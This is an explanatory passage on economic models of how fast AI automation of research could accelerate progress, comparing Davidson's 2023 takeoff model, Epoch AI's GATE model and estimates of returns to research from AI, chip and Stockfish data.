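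The gap of four orders of magnitude means that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. To estimate it, Davidson considered several kinds of evidence:

- OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.
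- People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held for much larger differences, which Davidson admits is a heroic assumption, a brain ten times as large would be worth 120 points. This suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.
- Partly automating a job often means reorganising it. By the time AI is good enough to make that worthwhile, it may not be far from doing the whole job, so the gap could be small.
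- Some tasks may require training on work that takes months instead of seconds. In that case the gap could be more than five orders of magnitude.

These considerations don't really point to 4 in particular, and Davidson thinks anything from about 1 to 8 is plausible. If the compute required for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap makes the transition longer but brings full automation sooner, because partly capable AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up progress.

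The evidence for the feedback inputs is uneven too. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its own later model, gives Davidson's hardware estimate as 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1, based on data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The software estimate of 1.25 is much less reliable, because Davidson had only a "shaky" estimate of how fast research spending had grown. This uncertainty matters because 1.25 is only just above 1, the threshold in the simplest replacement model.

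### About three years, with a wide range

Davidson built up the result in stages, which makes it possible to see how much each part contributes.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple model with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

In the simple model, effective compute in the largest training run initially grows about fivefold a year. Growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year once companies can no longer increase the share of the world's chips used in a single run. The full model adds bottlenecks that slow this growth, but AI automation then makes the transition about 2.5 times as fast.

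The effect isn't larger, even though research speeds up enormously towards the end, because most of the time is spent in the early part, when AI isn't helping much. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of progress by 1/(1−f), and f rises steadily from 0 to 1 as effective compute crosses the gap on a logarithmic scale. The speed becomes infinite at the end, but crossing the gap still takes half as long as it would without AI.

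The final estimate comes from 10,000 simulations, each with a different set of inputs. The simulations excluded cases in which AI would already have been automating a noticeable share of work in 2023, which left a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude and lowered the median estimate from five years to about four. The possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work lowered it further, to about three.

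The median time from partial to full automation is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of simulations run from 0.8 to 12.5 years, counting only those that reach full automation by 2100. The median date for full automation is 2043. The model's website gives 3.6 years and 2045, presumably from a different run. Because some people found Davidson's median training requirement too high, he also tried one of about 10^31 FLOP, which gives medians of 1.7 years and late 2033.

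Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In the median simulation, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years ten years before full automation, and every 0.2 years one year before. The doubling time for world output falls from 21 years to 0.7 years. Davidson thinks this is too fast because the model leaves out delays in adopting AI.

To find out which inputs mattered most for the length of the transition, he moved each one from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. In order of importance, he concluded that they were:

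1. the compute needed for full automation
2. the gap between 20% and 100% automation
3. how much duplication reduces the gain from adding researchers (λ)
4. returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research (ρ)
7. how far extra thinking time can replace training compute

The training requirement affects the length of the takeoff as well as its date. If full automation needs relatively little compute, the gap between partial and full automation can't be very wide, and companies still have plenty of room to put more of the world's chips into a single run. The ranking of parameters also depends on the ranges Davidson chose. He was unsure of the training requirement by many orders of magnitude, so its place near the top is unsurprising. ρ ranks low, but people eventually lose all their tasks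 in Davidson's model, which makes the bottleneck temporary. σ could still be important in models where people keep some tasks indefinitely.

### The 2023 inputs in hindsight

The table compares some of Davidson's assumptions with later figures. The right-hand column uses the values Epoch AI's researchers chose for their own model in 2025.

| Quantity | Davidson (2023) | *GATE* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
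| Yearly investment | Tens of billions of dollars in AI software and hardware | About $200 billion in compute in 2024 |
| Largest training run | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Operations per dollar | Double every 3 years at first | Double every 2.5 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles every 9 to 16 months |

Investment probably grew faster than Davidson expected, but the comparison is rough. He assumed that even after investors recognized AI's potential, spending on AI chips would double only about every three years. The $200 billion is an approximate total for the major AI firms, with a range of $50 billion to $800 billion. If the true figure is near $50 billion, investment may have grown little.

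The figures for the largest training run are also estimates, but rounding can't explain an increase of about 17-fold. At Davidson's initial rate of fivefold a year, that increase would take about 21 months, and his rate includes better algorithms, which the 17-fold figure leaves out. For total AI compute, his assumptions about spending and chip prices imply initial growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Kwa's 2026 forecast assumes 2.6-fold.

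Of Davidson's numbers, the one for algorithmic efficiency looks most clearly too low. He knew that most measurements showed a doubling every one to two years, but he chose 2.5 years because he followed Cotra in assuming, as a precaution, that algorithms for training very general AI would improve more slowly. In the GPT-2 example that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2026, efficiency improved 700-fold over seven years, a doubling about every nine months. Davidson's rate would have produced only a sevenfold improvement. Progress in training a small model from 2019 may not carry over fully to the most advanced systems, but the difference is very large.

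Davidson estimated that a faster rate of software progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years. That would move the 2044 date in his best-guess scenario to roughly 2039 to 2042, before accounting for any change in investment. But this kind of check can't settle the two most important inputs, because nobody will know how much compute full automation takes until AI achieves it. His dates are forecasts from 2023 that depend heavily on a training requirement nobody has been able to test.

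### Delays, data and sudden jumps

Davidson lists several things the model leaves out, including delays in automating work. In the model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to, and the people it displaces immediately move to other tasks. In reality both would take time, although he expects shorter delays in AI research than in products for the public.

The model leaves out data as well. It treats compute and software as the only inputs to better AI, but developers also need good training data and realistic environments in which AI can practise. Davidson notes that the supply of high-quality data isn't doubling every one to three years, as compute and software efficiency were. The transition could be slower than the model predicts if data takes a long time to collect, or faster if AI makes data easy to produce.

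AI also improves smoothly in the model, but a sudden advance could cross even a wide gap quickly. Davidson gave about a 6% chance that AI would make a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. After allowing for jumps and delays, he raised the probability of a transition shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, but otherwise expected transitions to take about 30% longer. His personal median for the wider economy remained three years, with a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

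The history of game-playing AI is a reason to expect a slower transition. AI took decades to get from amateur level to beating the best players at chess, Go and checkers, so going from partial to almost full automation of cognitive work in a few years may seem unlikely. Davidson suggests that progress in those games may have been slower because investment grew more slowly and AI wasn't automating the research. He adds that professional players are the better comparison for a model about paid work, and they cover a much narrower range of ability than all players do. These are reasonable replies, but he considers the question unresolved.

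### What GATE changed

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model shares much of the structure of Davidson's. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, the tasks are complements, and full automation takes about 10^36.5 FLOP. But Epoch AI replaced Davidson's assumptions about investment with an idealised planner, who divides the world's output between consumption, equipment, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. The model doesn't need a "wake-up" date, because the planner can foresee the gains from automation and invest in advance.

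GATE also makes rapid expansion more difficult. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, and building them too quickly drives up the cost. With the default settings, adding chips at a rate equal to the whole existing stock per year costs ten times the ordinary price. Progress in hardware and software efficiency slows as each approaches its upper limit. If software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient, for example, its growth potential has halved by the time it is 100 times as efficient. GATE sets the substitution parameter ρ to −0.65, which makes substitution slightly harder than Davidson's −0.5 does.

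The most important change for research is that GATE makes money the only research input, with no separate CES functions for hardware and software research. AI labour enters only the production of goods and services, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. *GATE* also assumes that a 1% increase in spending buys only about 0.35% more research labour. The default values in its text therefore imply returns to research spending of about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software, well below Davidson's 5 and 1.25.

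Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that economic growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure whether full automation is possible, and workers who can't change tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation and passed 30% a year around full automation.

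The investment results are much less believable. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than 100 times the $200 billion that Epoch AI's researchers used as an estimate for 2024. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward is worth almost any expense to a planner who is sure it will work. Accounting for investors' uncertainty and developers' limited gains lowers initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference from actual spending, and they call the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI had already advised against treating the results as precise predictions when it announced the model, *GATE* (2025). Investment probably grows far too fast under Epoch AI's planner, after growing too slowly under Davidson's fixed rates.

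GATE leaves out data as well. Its developers also cite work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph showing that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. A single measure of effective compute can't represent this limit, because adding chips doesn't help with steps that have to happen one after another.

Another reason some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious is that software can't improve explosively by itself in the model, because research needs money that comes from the whole economy. Potlogea and Ho say that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the world economy grew by about 1,000% in the same year. In Davidson's model, AI researchers work on software directly, so software can improve rapidly before the rest of the economy catches up.

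## What happens once AI can replace every researcher?

Unlike GATE, a simple replacement model leaves out the wider economy. If AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed, the idea production function shows why r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### The condition for acceleration

Let C be the compute that runs AI researchers, and let A measure how efficiently their software uses it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so research effort is

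R = C · A

Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = (C·A)^λ · A^(−β) = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from Charles Jones's 1995 equation and takes the same steps. Because C is constant, it affects how fast progress starts but not whether it speeds up. The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is larger than β or, equivalently, if r = λ/β is above 1.

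The equation also shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or equivalently 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). Suppose λ is 0.6. If r is 1.2, β is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If r is 0.8, β is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The table shows how these small differences add up if the first doubling takes a month.

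| Doublings of A | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 months | 5 months | 6.2 months |
| 10 | 7.5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 20 | 11 months | 20 months | 5 years |
| 40 | 14 months | 40 months | 48 years |

When r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings take a total of about 15 months, so A becomes infinite after that time. As with the Type II explosions of Aghion and colleagues, something outside the equation would have to stop the process first. The first few doublings look similar in all three columns, so we might not be able to tell which path AI was on even with good data from the early months.

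### Why full automation isn't enough

Full automation lets AI supply the researchers, but it doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months, later ones are shorter still, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

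Full automation could still cause a large one-off jump in speed. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train a leading model could already run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expect that number to be in the millions by the time AI can do all AI research. They guess that the efficiency of AI software, which they estimate was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. The jump could be smaller at first if AI has to think for a long time to match a person. If AI needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, 10 million AIs would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

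If AI speeds up software progress enough at first, progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year, which they consider roughly equal to recent yearly progress from software and hardware together. In a more extreme example, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years of progress at the recent rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one. If the first doubling takes a month but r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. These examples ignore duplicated work. Including it would bring all the paths closer to steady exponential growth.

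The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but several years' worth of progress could happen in one year even if r is 1 or less. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, based on past rates of software progress and growth in the number of researchers. They see limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model as the two main obstacles, but think AI developers could plausibly work around both.

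### How much progress in one year?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn this reasoning into a forecast. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Three parameters largely determine the result:

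- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software progress becomes when this AI is first put to work. The median is 8 and the range is 2 to 32.
- **Returns to research** have a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.
- **The distance to the limits of software** is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency, with a median of 11.

Research effort in their model combines cognitive labour and experimental compute with equal weight, so labour's exponent is 0.3 when λ is 0.6. Their r already includes this effect, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually than in the simple model. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and about 5% more when r is 0.8.

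Nobody has yet seen AI that can replace every researcher, so Davidson and Houlden put together several indirect estimates of the initial speed-up. Some come from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Ask five AI researchers for the total effect | 10 times |
| Ask them about each source of the speed-up separately | 28 times |
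| Ask researchers how much having less compute would slow them down | 21 times |
| *AI 2027*'s analysis of specific gains | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Simple growth model | 15 times |

The five researchers surveyed put the total effect on AI progress at between 2 and 20 times, averaging 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled that to get the figure for software, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. In the third method, researchers said they would make 40% less progress with a tenth of the compute, and the *AI 2027* team worked out the effect of having many more researchers share the same chips. The growth model isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same guesses for λ and for labour's weight as the forecast.

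The median of 8 is lower than most of these figures because Davidson and Houlden wanted to be cautious. Less capable AI will probably already have made some of the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives. But the evidence is mostly a few people's answers to hypothetical questions, and the result is very sensitive to this estimate. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything afterwards happen twice as fast.

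How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is even more of a guess. A human brain might do the equivalent of about 10^24 operations during 30 years of learning, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes about 10^28. Software would then need to become 10,000 times as efficient just to match human learning. They allow for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement, since people learn from limited and often irrelevant material and brains face physical constraints that software doesn't. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero, so even an explosion eventually ends.

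They ran many simulations with different parameter values and counted how often software alone produced several years of AI progress in a short time. A "year" of progress is the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. Adding a gradual build-up to full automation raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, partly because that version of the model starts with higher returns and more room for improvement.

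In the middle of this range, with every parameter at its median, nearly all the extra progress comes from the initial jump in speed and little from later acceleration. The first doubling of software takes about 11 days, and the doubling time falls only to about 10 days before r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times in a recent year, which amounts to a little over three years of overall progress. A steady eightfold speed-up would have produced 32 doublings. Acceleration matters much more in the simulations that produce ten years of progress in one, which generally requires both high returns and a distant limit.

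### When chips and the economy join in

Holding compute fixed keeps the model simple, but AI could also do research on chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Davidson and Houlden, with Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, address this wider problem in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which studies feedback loops in networks of technologies. As Ord describes their model, AI can do research as well as a person can, and A measures the AI's computational efficiency.

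The basic effect of linking technologies follows from the rule that long-run growth in a technology is r times the growth of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and spending on chips is constant. The number of AI researchers then grows at the combined rate of the two technologies:

growth of research effort = growth of software + growth of hardware

Each technology grows at its own r times this rate, so together they keep accelerating if

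r for software + r for hardware > 1

Software progress alone would die out with an r of 0.7, and so would hardware progress alone with an r of 0.5. When both advance, their r values add up to 1.2, because each provides researchers for the other. The values Davidson used in 2023, 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware, add up to about 6.25.

Economic output adds an investment loop like the one in Aghion and colleagues' model, because part of any extra output goes into chips for more AI researchers. This loop is weak by itself because r for the economy's general technology is only about 1/3. If capital earns a third of income, each 1% improvement in general technology eventually raises output by 1.5%, so the loop adds 0.5 to the sum. The loop is stronger if AI also helps produce goods, since better chips and software then raise output directly.

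The amount of automation needed depends on whether the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks. If σ between research tasks is 1, as in Zeira's model, AI doing a share f of the research multiplies the sum by f. Davidson's 2023 inputs then give these thresholds for self-sustaining acceleration:

| Feedback loops included | Share of research AI must do |
|---|---|
| Software | 80% |
| Software and hardware | 16% |
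| Software, hardware and general technology, with output reinvested | 15% |
| The same, with AI also doing a fifth of the work of producing goods | 10% |

These are rough calculations from the 2023 inputs, not estimates from the 2026 paper. The low thresholds are also a reason to doubt that σ is 1. Engineers have relied on computers to design chips for decades. With an r of 5, having computers do just over 20% of hardware research should have been enough to make progress accelerate in chips alone, but the number of operations a dollar buys still takes more than two years to double.

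If σ is below 1 and humans still do a fixed share of the tasks, growth can't explode, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. An explosion would therefore require AI to do all the research in at least one complete loop. Software research alone could be enough if r for software is above 1 and experimental compute isn't a severe bottleneck. A loop that depends on hardware would also need machines to run the laboratories and build the chips.

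### How long does each round take?

All these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the system can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it can matter more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to produce and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into one year, and AI capability would become infinite by the end of that year even if every generation added only the same fixed amount. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. Only a finite number of generations can then happen by any given date, so capability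 stays finite however much each one adds.

The same is true whenever there is a minimum generation time. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a fixed date. In the continuous equation with a constant r, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time, which is why economists tend to treat such growth in their models as a sign of a coming singularity. Ord gives the example of an AI whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would never become infinite.

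Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. Better training methods take months to develop and use, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He suggests that growth in an explosion might start at its human pace, accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reached its minimum, and level off as AI approached some limit.

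This matters for Davidson and Houlden's forecast even though their model already has a ceiling. If a new generation of AI took three months to produce, only four would fit into the first year, and each would have to make software about 90 times as good to reach 26 doublings. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which training runs get shorter as progress accelerates, at the expense of some of the software gains. None of their main probabilities moved by more than two percentage points. But that version lets training time keep shrinking, while Ord expects it to reach a minimum. If the minimum is a few weeks, the most dramatic simulations look much less plausible, but a severalfold speed-up remains possible.

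Data from the early part of an explosion couldn't show whether growth will reach a singularity either. Ord points out that this depends on the whole future path, so finding that r is above 1 over some period is only limited evidence. He recommends that AI companies measure their generation times and suggests that governments could require them to report the figures. He also warns against taking comfort from the mathematics, because a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without any explosion.

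### Is a smarter researcher the same as more researchers?

The equation R = C · A is easiest to defend when better software only reduces the computing power needed to run AI. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He sees this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

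Eth and Davidson account for smarter AI by converting improvements in capability into extra copies. If an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would, they count it as one doubling of software. They defend this as a choice of units. The definition is harmless, but they also assume that λ and β stay the same when most of the "copies" are really gains in intelligence.

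With Davidson and Houlden's median values, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster. An AI smart enough to make progress eight times as fast would therefore count as about 1,000 copies. Adding 1,000 average researchers might achieve much less, because there may be ideas that no number of them would ever have. But the model assumes that each further step in intelligence speeds up research by about the same proportion as the last, not that the two workforces are interchangeable. This assumption could hold even if adding ordinary researchers had stopped helping long before.

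There is little evidence on how much intelligence beyond the human range would speed up research. The gains could be larger than the model assumes if each new level of intelligence makes new ideas easy to find, in which case past research is a poor guide to how hard the next discoveries will be. They could be smaller if progress depends mostly on experiments, which a smarter researcher can choose better but still has to wait for. Davidson and Houlden use small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity to estimate that doubling training efficiency has about the same effect as quadrupling the number of AI researchers. On that estimate, a tenfold gain in training efficiency has the same effect as 100 times as many researchers and makes research about four times as fast.

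This conversion doubles their estimate of r, so they also checked what happens without it. Counting only improvements that make AI cheaper to run, they get an r between 1 and 2, which they consider broadly consistent with their median of 1.2. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because they reached 1.2 by reducing a much higher figure to allow for fixed compute, a fixed scale of hardware and returns that worsen over time, and the check leaves out those reductions. Applying them in the same proportions would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. By their own numbers, then, r exceeds 1 only when gains in intelligence are counted too.

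## How are the returns to research estimated?

Economists can't observe λ or β directly, so they usually estimate r from measurements of how fast a technology has improved and how fast research on it has grown. For AI, these estimates fall both above and below 1. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as improvement and as research.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology, g_A, is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms and following both sides over time gives

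growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If technology grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, which leaves the familiar rule that technology grows r times as fast as research effort. Rearranging it gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Cunningham and colleagues apply this formula to AI research. They think it is a reasonable approximation because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they expect it to fail if AI sharply speeds up progress.

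Research effort has several inputs, which grow at different rates. Suppose a company spends its research budget as effectively as it can. The last dollar it spends on researchers must then add as much research as the last dollar it spends on compute, or the company would move money from one to the other. This means that 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. The growth rate of effort is therefore a weighted average:

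g_R = sum over all inputs of (share of spending × growth rate of the input)

For AI, the inputs are human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute (here, the computing power that runs AI systems doing research). If companies misjudge how useful an input is, the weights reflect that error.

Another method is to adjust total research spending for growth in input prices. This requires a price index for AI research, and nobody has a good one because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

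### From r = 1 to r = 2

In these formulas, a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues use this rate for both the numerator and the denominator.

For technology, they rely on Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. That figure covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For research effort, they cite several estimates:

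- Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.
- The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.
- About 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.
- Researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing some earlier models.

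If researchers get a third of the spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, and compute gets the rest and grows 3.3-fold, effort grows threefold. Cunningham and colleagues don't know how companies divide their research spending, so they assume that both inputs roughly triple, in which case the weights don't matter. With efficiency and effort both tripling, r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the threshold for acceleration in the simplest replacement model.

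Small changes in these inputs move r a long way. The table shows r for growth rates that are all fairly plausible.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Cunningham and colleagues also list the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates, which cover the whole process of developing a model instead of pretraining alone. Effort could have grown fivefold a year if experimental compute kept up with the largest training runs, which have grown four- to fivefold a year. Even with that growth in effort, r is above 1 if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

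The measure of research effort should cover everything that contributed to the measured progress. If A includes gains from better training data, R should include what companies spend on data, but there are almost no figures for that. Dividing tenfold progress by the growth in researchers and chips alone could make r look too high.

The other large gap is inference compute, which Cunningham and colleagues leave out for now, partly because their efficiency figure comes from 2024, before inference compute mattered much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this compute averaged 5% of research spending over those months and everything else grew at its usual rate, effort would have grown about 2.2-fold in half a year instead of 1.7-fold. With efficiency tripling each year, dividing its growth rate by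 that of effort would then give an r of about 0.7. But the calculation assumes steady growth, and this was a sudden jump. New effort takes time to produce results, so a calculation made just after a jump would understate r.

### Chips and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found that ideas were getting harder to find in every field they studied, including agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, but r differed greatly between fields.

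For the whole American economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital can't explain. That productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. That makes r about 0.27, close to the 0.32 Bloom and colleagues reached by a slightly different method.

The same calculation gives a much higher value, about 5, for computer chips. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year, while the 18-fold rise in researchers over more than four decades works out to a little under 7% a year. Research grew at similar rates in the two cases, so almost all of the difference comes from how fast the measure of technology grew.

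This means r depends on the units. If economists measured chips by the square root of their density, r would be half as large, even though the history of the industry would be the same. For r to show whether AI research will speed up, A must measure something that enlarges the research workforce in proportion, as it does in the equation R = C · A.

Research was also difficult to measure. Bloom and colleagues measured it by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. They wanted to study more cases, such as the falling price of light, but couldn't work out which research to count, since electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

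*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tests how much the American data can show about the returns to research. It adds random shocks to the idea production function and uses maximum likelihood to find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. Its best estimate of r is about 0.25, which agrees well with the simpler calculations.

But Erdil and colleagues couldn't show that research effort had affected productivity at all. The two series rise together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations. The data are compatible with a λ of 0, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Erdil and colleagues don't claim that λ is 0, but they argue that anyone who uses the estimate must have other reasons to believe that more research produces more progress. It is hard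 to doubt that researchers matter to some extent, so this is a better reason to distrust the exact value of r than to reject the model.

### What a chess program shows about the simple method

Erdil and colleagues found much better data in the development of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have been improving for years. They converted its playing strength into software efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency.

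The measure of research effort was the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's shared testing platform. The data contain 255 observations between 2013 and 2024 and include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23% a year, so the simple method gives an r of about 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, although the lower one isn't precise enough to rule out an r of 1.

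The equation at the start of this section explains the gap. Erdil and colleagues estimate that λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48. With testing growing by 23% a year, efficiency could have grown steadily by only about 19% a year. It grew by 55%. These values imply that such fast growth could not last and that the growth rate should have been falling by about 17% a year. Much of the progress happened because good ideas were still easy to find, but the simple method wrongly attributes it to the growth in testing.

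AI research could have the same problem, since it is also a young field with very fast progress. Past progress has been smooth, which is some evidence against this, but a slowly falling growth rate can be hard to distinguish from a steady one using only a few years of noisy data.

Even the Stockfish result could be biased, because volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly. Progress would then cause effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects but didn't find one.

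### Estimates from a single observation

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field. They analyzed these rates with a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting 90% range for r was about 0.03 to 37. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

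| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

(Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and the figure describes how few trials it needs. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, and linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources.)

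All four medians are above 1, but three of the ranges include values well below 1. The fourth range, for SAT solvers, is based on the weakest data on progress. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual doubling time for hardware with a paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The ranges also depend on the equation being right and on the number of authors being a good measure of effort. Neither assumption can be tested with only one observation per field.

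The estimates most often used in the debate about AI come from similar data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Two of the three 90% ranges include 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but stress that the data are limited.

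They also calculate how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

That speed depends on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect duplicated work to keep λ below 1, and earlier studies summarised by Erdil and colleagues tend to find fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly four years. So even with an accurate estimate of r, the speed of an acceleration would remain quite uncertain.

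### Who and what to count

Miscounting researchers by a constant factor doesn't bias the estimate of r, because r depends only on growth rates. If half of a company's staff have always worked in research, its total headcount grows as fast as its number of researchers. But AI companies have also hired people to sell and support their products. If those teams grew faster than the research teams, headcount overstates the growth in research effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

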